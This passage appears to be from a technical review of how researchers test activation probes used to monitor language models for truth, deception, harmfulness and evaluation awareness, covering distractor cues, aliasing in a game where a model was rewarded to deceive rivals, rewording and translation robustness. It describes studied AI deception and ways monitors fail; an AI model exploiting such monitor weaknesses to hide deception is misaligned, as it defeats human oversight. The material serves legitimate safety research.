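Another theorem covers probabilities between 0 and 1. It shows that any probe can be changed to match any other way of answering the questions without changing its consistency or confidence term. Wherever the two disagree, the change replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This reverses the probe's answer but leaves the consistency term unchanged, because p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 only changes sign before it is squared. The original confidence term favours low probabilities, so the theorem uses a corrected one, the square of the smallest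 of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both terms are 0.01 before and after.

Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can produce such scores, or that training would find them. But *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a linear probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 training examples fits them perfectly whether or not there is any signal. By the same reasoning, a CCS probe of that size, trained on 50 pairs, could get close to zero loss with almost any h. So if CCS finds truth, it must be because of which low-loss probe the training happens to reach.

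### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features probes learn in practice. They trained 50 CCS probes from different starting weights on film-review activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They also tried the principal-component method and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. All three methods distinguished positive from negative reviews well when the prompts contained no distractor.

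They then ended half of the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The principal-component method and k-means instead identified which word had been added, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional expert called Alice. The methods predicted her opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The instruction-tuned model Flan-T5-XXL was more resistant and showed a clear effect only when the prompt stated her view five times.

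Alice can also mislead a probe without stating any opinion about the text being classified. In a topic classification test, the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would have given, though they remained accurate on other topics. The other methods mostly stayed accurate.

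Laurito and colleagues, whose cluster normalisation reduces such distractions, found weaker effects. Alice's stated opinion influenced only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B, although it often influenced probes on other models. They also could not reproduce a result on the topic-classification dataset, where they got high accuracy on three models.

They did confirm that harmless instructions can change the accuracy of unsupervised methods. Telling Mistral-7B to interpret claims literally raised the accuracy of the principal-component method from 0.66 to 0.79 and that of CCS from 0.66 to 0.73. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with or without the instruction, so the activations contained the information in both cases, but the unsupervised methods found it less often with the default prompt.

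### How a constant word can pass the negation check

The random-word result seems to contradict the table above. Both statements in a pair end with the same random word, so a probe that detects "Banana" should give them the same score and fail the check. Samuel Marks raised this objection in comments on a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the model represents combinations of the random word and the proposed answer, which the usual normalisation does not remove. Laurito and colleagues give the same explanation.

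Let e be 1 if the statement labels the review positive and −1 if it labels it negative, and let b be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product eb has opposite values in the two statements of a pair, so it passes the check. A probe that reads eb classifies every banana prompt as "positive" and every shed prompt as "negative".

Truth is also a product of this form. If r is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the statement is true when er = 1. A normalisation step that removed every such product would therefore also remove truth.

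Marks ran his own experiments and found that models do represent such combinations along linear directions, even when the combinations have no obvious use. In the discussion of his post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, he doubts that data augmentation can deal with them, because nobody can balance a training set against every combination of irrelevant features. Shah expects most of these directions to be much weaker than the directions for basic features, and so to matter less. He still likes linear probes and paired statements, but would almost always train the probes with labels.

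### What the distractor experiments imply

Farquhar and colleagues think there is a more than 95% chance that CCS will not directly help with alignment, and a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency methods in general will not. They expect capable models to represent what other people and agents believe. Another person's beliefs about a statement and its negation can be as consistent as the model's own, so adding more consistency conditions would not distinguish the two.

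Their experiments support the first estimate better than this broader argument. They acknowledge that the probe in the Alice experiment may not represent her beliefs, because it could simply detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the proposed answer. An attempt to find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance produced inconsistent, inaccurate probes. One commenter questioned the goal, arguing that a model trained only to predict human text has no knowledge of its own for a probe to find.

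The results are less of a problem for a developer who has labels. Labels can rule out "Banana", so the symmetry only has to narrow the choice among directions that already predict the label. The monitor could still learn a cue that agrees with the labels and obeys the symmetry.

### Stress tests in 2026

In February 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested unsupervised methods under more realistic conditions. It also tested easy-to-hard methods, which train a probe on an easy labelled task (comparing numbers) and apply it to a harder one, and found no method of either kind reliable.

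In one test, methods had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct after an irrelevant feature was added to one of them at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even though the prompt was about correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components.

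Another test, closer to monitoring, involved detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those examples, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length.

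Imbalance is a particular problem for methods based on negation. If every claim in the training set is correct, the "Yes" statement is the true one in every pair, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the truth signal along with the effect of the word. CCS and the principal-component method performed significantly worse when trained only on correct mathematical solutions. They did as well as usual, or better, when trained only on incorrect solutions, which is odd because the same argument should apply.

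Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has labels, and without labels a developer may be unable to notice these failures. Combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training helped in some tests, but not reliably.

### Perfect aliasing

In a training set of only correct claims, truth and the word "Yes" are the same label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing and shows that it can also mislead probes trained with labels.

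The experiments use a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the prescribed answer is always the true bit, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained only on conversations with allies have identical labels and end up with identical weights.

With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. Write h₁ for an activation when the bit is 1 and h₀ for one when it is 0. As a truth probe, the classifier has an AUROC of

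A = P(s(h₁) > s(h₀))

with ties counting as one half. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative examples change places, so the AUROC is P(s(h₀) > s(h₁)) = 1 − A. The two values add up to one regardless of what the probe has learned.

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for deceiving rivals until it answered them falsely in every trial tested. At the final layer, truth probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, but the same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 for the truth, so the 0.006 is not evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

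The probes trained on both groups had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The probes may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. This makes simple copying less likely, but the model did not reliably deceive rivals in that variant.

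Aliasing does not determine which property a probe will follow. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on allies still predicted the truth fairly well on those rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu also compared two probes trained on allies in Llama-3.1-8B under differently worded instructions. Both were perfectly accurate on allies under one of these wordings, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

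As with the quirky models, a paraphrase check cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. Replacing "ally" with "rival" can, because it reverses the prescribed answer but leaves the bit unchanged. A developer could use this swap as an invariance check without knowing any of the bits. A probe that ranks allies' bits correctly and rivals' bits in reverse would fail it.

Knowing which change to make is difficult. Deception outside a game rarely depends on one word in the prompt, and a developer may have no deceptive examples from a model that nobody has caught deceiving. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes a probe with training data designed to eliminate the confounders identified in earlier lie detectors, but such data can still contain unidentified confounders.

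### Control tasks

Other tests catch errors that a consistency check misses. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a flexible probe might simply memorise its training data. For a probe of grammar, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined

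selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 95% on the control has a selectivity of only 2 points, so memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy.

A probe that detects how-to phrasing instead of harm would have high selectivity, because phrasing predicts the real labels and is unrelated to the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this standard is too weak for a monitor.

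The control score also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) observes that the best solution to these control tasks is a lookup table with no learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on activations from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

A control can also target a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning. For the control, it trained a probe on labels shuffled only among examples at the same position, so the probe could learn only how often each position had a positive label. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat the control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. The same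 method should work for length, language or any other cue that a developer can record.

### New prompts and interventions

Some spurious directions come from chance correlations in a finite sample. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why these can dominate a regression probe trained without a penalty on large weights. Along each principal component, the probe's weight is the covariance with the target divided by the component's variance. For a component unrelated to the target, chance alone produces a weight of about

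σ_f / (σ_v√n)

where σ_f and σ_v are the standard deviations of the target and the component, and n is the number of examples. With 8,000 examples and σ_f = 1, the weight is about 0.01 if σ_v is 1, but about 1.1 if σ_v is 0.01.

Testing on separate prompts catches this mistake. When Emneby and colleagues predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations, the unpenalised probe's squared error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on new ones. With a suitable penalty, the error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

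A probe that relies on a spurious correlation can pass this test if the correlation also holds in new data. In a small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, yet changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had virtually no effect on the output. Stricter data splits help with some of these correlations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) holds out whole problems from training and, in a separate test, holds out a whole type of error, so a probe can't succeed by recognising a template or the wording of one error type.

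Interventions test whether the model uses a direction. In the birth-year experiment, Emneby and colleagues took pairs of people, replaced one person's value along the direction with the other's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved accordingly. The squared error was 13.7 for the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 for the best penalised probe. A direction trained for interventions reached 6.4.

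A monitor only has to read a property, so failing this test does not disqualify it. In the ally-and-rival game, Jayabahu steered with the direction that identified the true bit perfectly, and it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Passing is not decisive either, since a model may well use how-to phrasing when it writes an answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a direction is also weak evidence about whether the model needs the property, because the information may remain available along other directions.

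| Test | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Reliance on a cue that responds to the change differently from the property | Reliance on a cue that responds in the same way |
| Control task with random labels | Memorisation | Any cue that really predicts the label |
| New prompts of the same kind | Chance correlations | Correlations that persist |
| Prompts on which a known cue and the property disagree | Reliance on that cue | Cues that nobody has separated from the property |
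| Intervention on the direction | A direction that does not affect the output | A spurious cue that the model uses |

### Training on the check

A consistency check is less useful as a test if the developer has already used it in training. Suppose half of all candidate probes read the right property, and 95% of those probes pass the check, while only 20% of the spurious ones do. A probe that passes then has an 83% chance of being right. If training penalises inconsistency until 95% of the spurious probes also pass, that chance falls back to 50%.

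Training with the penalty may still have improved the probe by making it rely less on cues that the check exposes, but passing the check is no longer evidence that it did. Testing the probe on paraphrases it wasn't trained on can show whether the invariance extends to new text. However, a probe that relies on popular belief would pass that test too.

A consistency check is a better test when it uses a change that the developer did not train on. For example, a developer could train on paraphrases and reserve translations for the final evaluation. The translations also have to stay out of model selection, because comparing fifty layers and keeping the one with the most consistent scores under translation is, in effect, training on translation.

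## Rewording tests of probes, and training on reworded data

A probe can get worse on reworded text because its direction depends on the original wording, or because the model represents the property less clearly in unusual text. Training on more varied text can correct the direction, but it cannot restore information that the activations have lost. Researchers have used three experimental designs, which answer different questions:

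| Design | What the researcher changes | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | Only the test text | The direction does not suit the new wording, or the signal is weaker |
| Refitted probe | The training text and the test text | The activations separate the classes less clearly |
| New defining prompts | The prompts that produce the two classes of training examples | The direction depends on how the developer defined the property |

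A probe trained on the original text can fail on reworded text even when a probe refitted on the reworded text works. Suppose activations have one coordinate for truth and one for a feature of the wording. In the original text, true statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), so difference in means gives w = (2, 2). If rewording reverses the wording feature, the averages become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the original probe scores both averages 0. A probe refitted on the reworded text has w = (2, −2), which separates true from false reworded statements but fails on the originals. Training on both versions gives w = (2, 0), which works for both.

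### Fixed probes on reworded questions and answers

The largest drop in probe performance on paraphrases may have little to do with the paraphrasing. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. At the best layers, linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. On reworded versions of 106 held-out questions, the original probe direction reached AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59.

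Zolfaghari reports no score for the same 106 questions in their original wording, and notes that the fine-tuned models in this test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. The results also suggest that something other than the rewording caused the low scores. Swapping in synonyms, restructuring the sentences, and translating them into another language and back all gave nearly the same AUROC (0.587, 0.593 and 0.579 for Llama-3.1-8B), even though some of these methods change a sentence much more than others. Probes trained on the original questions also transferred to exam questions in seven other subjects, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00, so it would be surprising if swapping in synonyms were enough to make them fail.

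A change of models could explain the drop. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned pairs of models on data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and probes still distinguished the two models in each pair with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a trace that has nothing to do with honesty. If the direction came from one pair of models and the reworded questions were run through another, a probe that relied on such traces would fail whatever the wording. Zolfaghari found that the control direction and the honesty direction were almost perpendicular, but this does not rule out the explanation, because each pair of models may have its own trace.

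*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. A probe trained on Qwen2-7B to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones had an AUROC of 0.998 on the training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, which the paper calls a 7.2% degradation. But this comparison changes the questions as well as the wording. Similar probes on the same model scored about 0.90 to 0.94 on new questions without rewording, so nearly all of the loss could be the usual gap between training and test data.

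The rewording was also very light. It put one of four phrases, such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put", in front of the answer. The probe read the activation at the last token, where the text was the same as before. Within the directions most relevant to correctness, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer. This is good evidence that the probe mostly ignores introductory phrases, but not that it would ignore new vocabulary or sentence structure.

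A cleaner experiment would run the original and reworded versions of the same held-out inputs through the same model and compare their scores directly, because an AUROC calculated only on reworded text can miss a shift in the scores. Suppose harmful requests score 4, harmless ones score 0, and the alarm threshold is 3. If a poetic style lowers every score by 2, the AUROC on poetic requests is still 1, but the monitor misses every harmful one.

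### Refitting probes on altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations themselves lose information. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, they altered true and false statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. They analysed more than 2,000 probes on ten models and four datasets. Their changes were typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation and the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They did not use ordinary paraphrases because they considered it hard to automate rewordings that keep the meaning and are also unfamiliar enough to the model.

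They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

exp(−(1/N) ∑ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The training data of the OLMo models are public, so Haller and colleagues could check the measure directly. Altered datasets with higher perplexity did tend to contain word sequences that were rarer in the training data, with a correlation of −0.69.

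Refitted probes generally became less accurate as perplexity rose. On simple statements, the linear and nonlinear probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, then declined. A method that asks the model whether the statement is correct and uses the probability of its answer also declined. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set, so gaps in the model's knowledge do not explain the decline.

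Negation was an exception. Refitted probes separated negated statements about as well as plain ones, whereas other researchers have found that probes trained on plain statements can fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that the trained probe is at fault, not the model's representation. If so, adding negated statements to the training data can help. For typing errors and unusual word order, probes did worse even after refitting, which suggests that adding such examples to the training data would recover only part of the loss.

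It is uncertain how much information the activations lose. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original text and used it for every altered version, but another layer might have separated the altered statements better. Random typing errors can also make a true statement false without changing its label, for example by turning "1969" into "1959".

Their comparisons between models are also hard to interpret. They summarise each decline as the slope of AUROC against perplexity, and on simple statements the nonlinear probe's slope ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. They call the slopes standardised, but one reached −5.3, and no slope could be steeper than −1 if both variables had been standardised. The slopes therefore probably depend on how widely perplexity varied. A model whose perplexity rises sharply after a typing error would have a nearly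 flat slope even if its probe became much worse.

The results for individual exam subjects fit this explanation. The six subjects with the steepest slopes all had an original perplexity below 9, while average perplexity ranged from about 5 to 21 across subjects. Haller and colleagues suggest that subjects with less familiar text may have more robust representations. The scale of the perplexity axis could also produce this pattern.

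### Changing the prompts that define a direction

Developers often lack natural examples of the property they want to detect, so they create them with prompts. One such property is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers look for it by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, though a prompt can announce a test in many ways.

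Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six test announcements and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs of framings, using the same tasks with every pair. When Noël computed a direction twice from the same pair, using different halves of the tasks, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

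The near-perfect similarity comes largely from the design, because subtraction mostly cancels the shared tasks and leaves the difference between the two framings. A single task recovered almost the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.99), so adding tasks would do little to make the direction less dependent on the prompts.

The figure of 0.37 may even overstate the agreement, because some of the pairs share a framing. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all of them, 39.9% to the test announcement and 31.5% to the description of ordinary use. Of the 35 other directions, five share a given direction's announcement and five share its description. The expected average similarity is therefore

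0.273 + (5/35)(0.399 + 0.315) ≈ 0.375

which matches the measured value. By the same reasoning, two directions without a framing in common would have a similarity of only about 0.27.

The choice of framing can also reverse a conclusion about model size. Noël tested how well the directions separated test questions from real user requests in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Separation improved with size (a correlation of +0.94) when the framing combined an announcement about human oversight with a description of an agent partway through a job, but worsened (−0.82) when the same announcement was paired with a description of a private chat. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. Four models are few for a correlation, but slopes from separate halves of the test items correlated at 0.78, so the trends were not just noise. The Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families also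 showed both positive and negative correlations.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, reported a clear relationship with size across 15 models, while a study by Archit Manek found a trend of the opposite sign. Both correlations fall within the range that Noël got by changing the framing. Correcting for the advantage of picking the best layer reduced Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56, but Noël could not test their result with other prompts.

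To work out how many framings a fair comparison needs, Noël used a standard formula for the reliability of a measurement:

R = V / (V + V_f/k + V_i/n + V_r/(kn))

V is the variance between models. V_f measures how much the ranking of models depends on the framing, V_i how much it depends on the test items, and V_r is the remaining variance. The study has k framings and n blocks of test items. In the Qwen2.5 data, V_f was 13.4 times as large as V_i, and a study with one framing had a reliability of 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, and adding unlimited framings to 0.541. Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.8 takes about nine framings if models differ as much as the published scores imply, and ten according to the OLMo-2 data.

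A developer who monitors a single model does not need to rank models, so the low similarity between directions is the more relevant result. However, it does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because the framings differ in meaning as well as wording. One describes a private chat and another an agent's unfinished job. Separating the two effects would require several paraphrases of each framing.

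The test items also made high scores easy to get. A classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël built directions from Manek's data after randomly flipping the labels, and these directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the usual score takes the best of dozens of layers and ignores whether the ranking is correct or reversed, so even a random direction has many chances to score well.

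### Instructions for deception probes

Deception probes depend on their prompts in much the same way. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on factual statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction, such as "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world". The statement itself was the same in both cases. They left out its last five tokens so that the probe could not simply judge whether it was true. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each design choice explained:

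| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31, and including very early layers would probably have increased the share due to layer choice. The instructions covered many types of deception, including white lies, concealment and lying under pressure, as well as different wordings of a general instruction, so the 70.6% does not estimate the effect of paraphrasing alone.

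Matching the instructions to the type of deception can help a lot. On one set of cases in which the model lies under pressure, the default instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the default instructions averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Using the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose those instructions by their scores on the test data. They argue that developers should decide which kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it.

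Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, although these probes may have used cues specific to each dataset.

Probes trained on contrasting instructions may mainly detect the instruction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also paired identical answers with honest and deceptive system prompts in its training data. All but one of the probes scored above 0.95 on a dataset where the system prompt again determined the label. But the best probe scored 0.706 on role-playing examples, where the content of the answer determined the label. Model size could also explain the lower score, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on role-playing.

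A paraphrase check cannot settle the question, because rewording "be deceptive" leaves the instruction in place.

### Verifying that a rewording keeps the label

A probe can also seem to fail because the rewordings are bad. Suppose a share ε of them reverse the correct label, equally often in both classes, but the developer keeps the old labels. A probe that classified every text correctly would then have an AUROC of

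(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

The first term covers pairs of examples in which both labels are right. The second covers pairs in which one label is wrong, which count half because they are ties. With 5% bad rewordings, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 0.95. If the only mistake is that some harmful requests become harmless, the AUROC would be 1 − ε/2, or 0.975. A drop of a few hundredths on reworded text may therefore be caused by bad rewordings rather than by the probe.

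One way to avoid bad rewordings is to use only templates that almost certainly preserve the meaning, as Cho and colleagues did with their introductory phrases, but such templates test very little. Translating a sentence into another language and back produces more varied text, but the result still has to be checked for changes in meaning, and Zolfaghari describes no such check.

A common automatic check is two-way entailment. A classifier judges whether the original and the new version each imply the other, and the developer keeps the pair only if both do. For example, "The bridge closed after the flood" implies "The bridge closed", but not the other way round, so the check would reject this shortened version. Cho and colleagues instead used it to group a model's generated answers by meaning.

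Entailment suits statements better than requests, which are neither true nor false. For requests, a developer can ask another language model whether the intent is the same, as in the earlier test of typing errors. A person can also label the reworded text without seeing the original. This directly tests whether the label is still correct, which is all the symmetry requires, even if some of the meaning has changed. But it is expensive, and it doesn't work for statements whose truth the person cannot judge.

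All of these filters can make a test too easy. An automatic judge is more likely to make mistakes on unusual sentences, and rejecting doubtful cases removes many of the rewordings that a probe would fail on. A developer can limit this by having people review a sample of the rejected rewordings and restoring the valid ones.

### Training on several styles

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which tested Google's Gemma 3 models, provides the clearest evidence that varied training helps. Probes trained on ordinary text reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on similar text but did badly when the style changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not used in training.

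An automated summary of the paper on the website Papernotes gives more detail. The experiment used eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Four of them went into the training data and the other four served as the test:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
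| Ordinary text and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The rows cover different test styles, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but the choice of styles is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.5 for the larger model. The experiment trained only the probes, so the information must already have been in the activations. As in the two-number example, the activations had a direction like (2, 0), but a probe trained only on ordinary text did not learn it.

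Training the probes on several styles also removed an apparent effect of model size. With ordinary training text, the probe for the 27-billion-parameter model was much less robust than the one for the 4-billion-parameter model, but after style training both did about equally well. As with Noël's framings, the original trend depended on the data used to build the probe.

However, these probes may not detect lies. According to Papernotes, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive in the main dataset may not involve deception, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie. If all the examples labelled honest are honest, the formula 1 − ε/2 applies, and a perfect lie detector would score between about 0.80 and 0.86 on these labels. A score of 0.998 is well above that range, which suggests that the probe detects the instruction to deceive. Adding styles cannot correct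 this, because the instruction predicts the label in every style.

Training on more varied types of falsehood may help more with that problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on what it calls the most diverse dataset of falsehoods to date. They were highly effective at catching models that lie about a hidden goal, where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. But the paper also argues for more expressive probes than the usual linear ones, so the data may not be the only reason for the improvement.

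A developer can also keep the training data unchanged and restrict which directions the probe may use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses a language model to read the examples that activate each principal component most and least, and judge whether the component reflects deception in general. Training a probe only on the highest-rated components closed 78% of the performance gap between an ordinary probe and one using the best possible selection of components in a test about insider trading, and 25% in a test about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The directions ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the training data.

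Cho and colleagues got a similar benefit without a judge. They kept only the five directions that best predicted the labels on one set of questions, then tested the probe on others. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions and from 0.69 to 0.79 on factual claims. Restricting the directions helps only if the training labels, or the judge, can distinguish the property from surface features. Style training makes that easier by removing the correlation between label and style.

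Another approach is to penalise differences between the scores of paraphrases, as VINC-S did for truth probes. Developers can also do this for guard models, which are separate language models that classify messages as safe or unsafe.

The choice of target score matters when developers train a guard model without labels to score rewordings of a request alike. Suppose the model blocks anything with a danger score above 0.5, and it scores four versions of one harmful request at 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so training all four scores towards the average would teach the model to let through the one version it had caught. If the developer knows that the request is harmful, they can use that label to train all four scores upwards instead.

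## Tests across languages

Translating a request changes its words but should not change its label. A proposal called language equivariance uses this to separate the meaning of a model's answers from their wording. The tester asks the model a yes-or-no moral question in English, has it translate the question into German, and asks the German version. If the model answers "yes" and "ja", or "no" and "nein", its answer depends on something the two sentences share, which the proposal takes to be their meaning. For open-ended questions, the tester asks the model whether its two answers are reasonable translations of each other.

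The proposal assumes that the translation preserves the meaning, that the model understands both languages, and that agreement doesn't come from a bias such as answering "yes" to everything. The first assumption is risky when the same model is speaker, translator and judge, because a model that misreads an English word may carry the mistake into German, and the results in the two languages would then match despite the error.

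The proposal also concerns answers, whereas a monitor reads activations. The simplest way for activations to respect translation is a fixed offset for each language ℓ:

φ(x_ℓ) ≈ φ(x) + t_ℓ

Every score then shifts by w·t_ℓ, so the English probe still ranks requests within the language correctly, but its alarm threshold is wrong. Translation could instead multiply the activations by a matrix, as renaming the squares did in the Othello experiment. An English probe could then fail even though the activations had lost no information. In the worst case, the model's activations for the translated text no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

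### English probes in nine other languages

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained harmfulness probes only on English prompts and tested them on machine translations. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, and grouped the languages by how much training data exists for them.

They ran the experiment twice, each time with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. In the easy version, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. In the hard version, both came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, along the lines of "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" (Balani and Panda describe both hard sets as safe at one point, but the counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.) The average AUROCs were:

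| Languages | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| High-resource (French, Spanish, Mandarin) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Mid-resource (Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi) | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Low-resource (Telugu, Swahili, Amharic) | 0.989 | 0.713 | 0.957 | 0.706 |

Amharic did worst. On the hard prompts its AUROC was 0.561 with Qwen and 0.547 with Aya, little better than guessing.

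Easy prompts can hide losses because their harmful and harmless classes differ in more than harm. Prompt length alone separated the easy classes with an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.534 for the hard ones. A probe that has learned to tell AdvBench's style from Alpaca's can keep working in Swahili even if the model barely represents the harm. On Aya, the easy probe worked best at layer 3 of 32 and the hard one at layer 20, which fits the easy probe relying on simpler features.

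AUROC also has a ceiling. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On Qwen's easy prompts, the English score rounds to 1.000, so d could be 4.7 or any larger number. Swahili scored 0.991, which corresponds to about 3.3, so at least a quarter of the gap had gone even though the AUROC had hardly moved. On the hard prompts, d fell from about 3.9 in English to 1.1 in Swahili, a loss of roughly 70%. The proportional loss on the easy prompts could have been just as large, since nobody can tell from a perfect score how wide the original gap was.

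However, the two versions also differ in their harmful prompts, and Balani and Panda trained a separate probe for each version at a different layer. To measure the effect of hard negatives alone, they would have to keep the same probe and harmful prompts and change only the harmless prompts.

Probes for harmful requests can wrongly flag harmless prompts that sound harmful, even when nothing has been translated. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts in an independent set, and that thresholds chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another.

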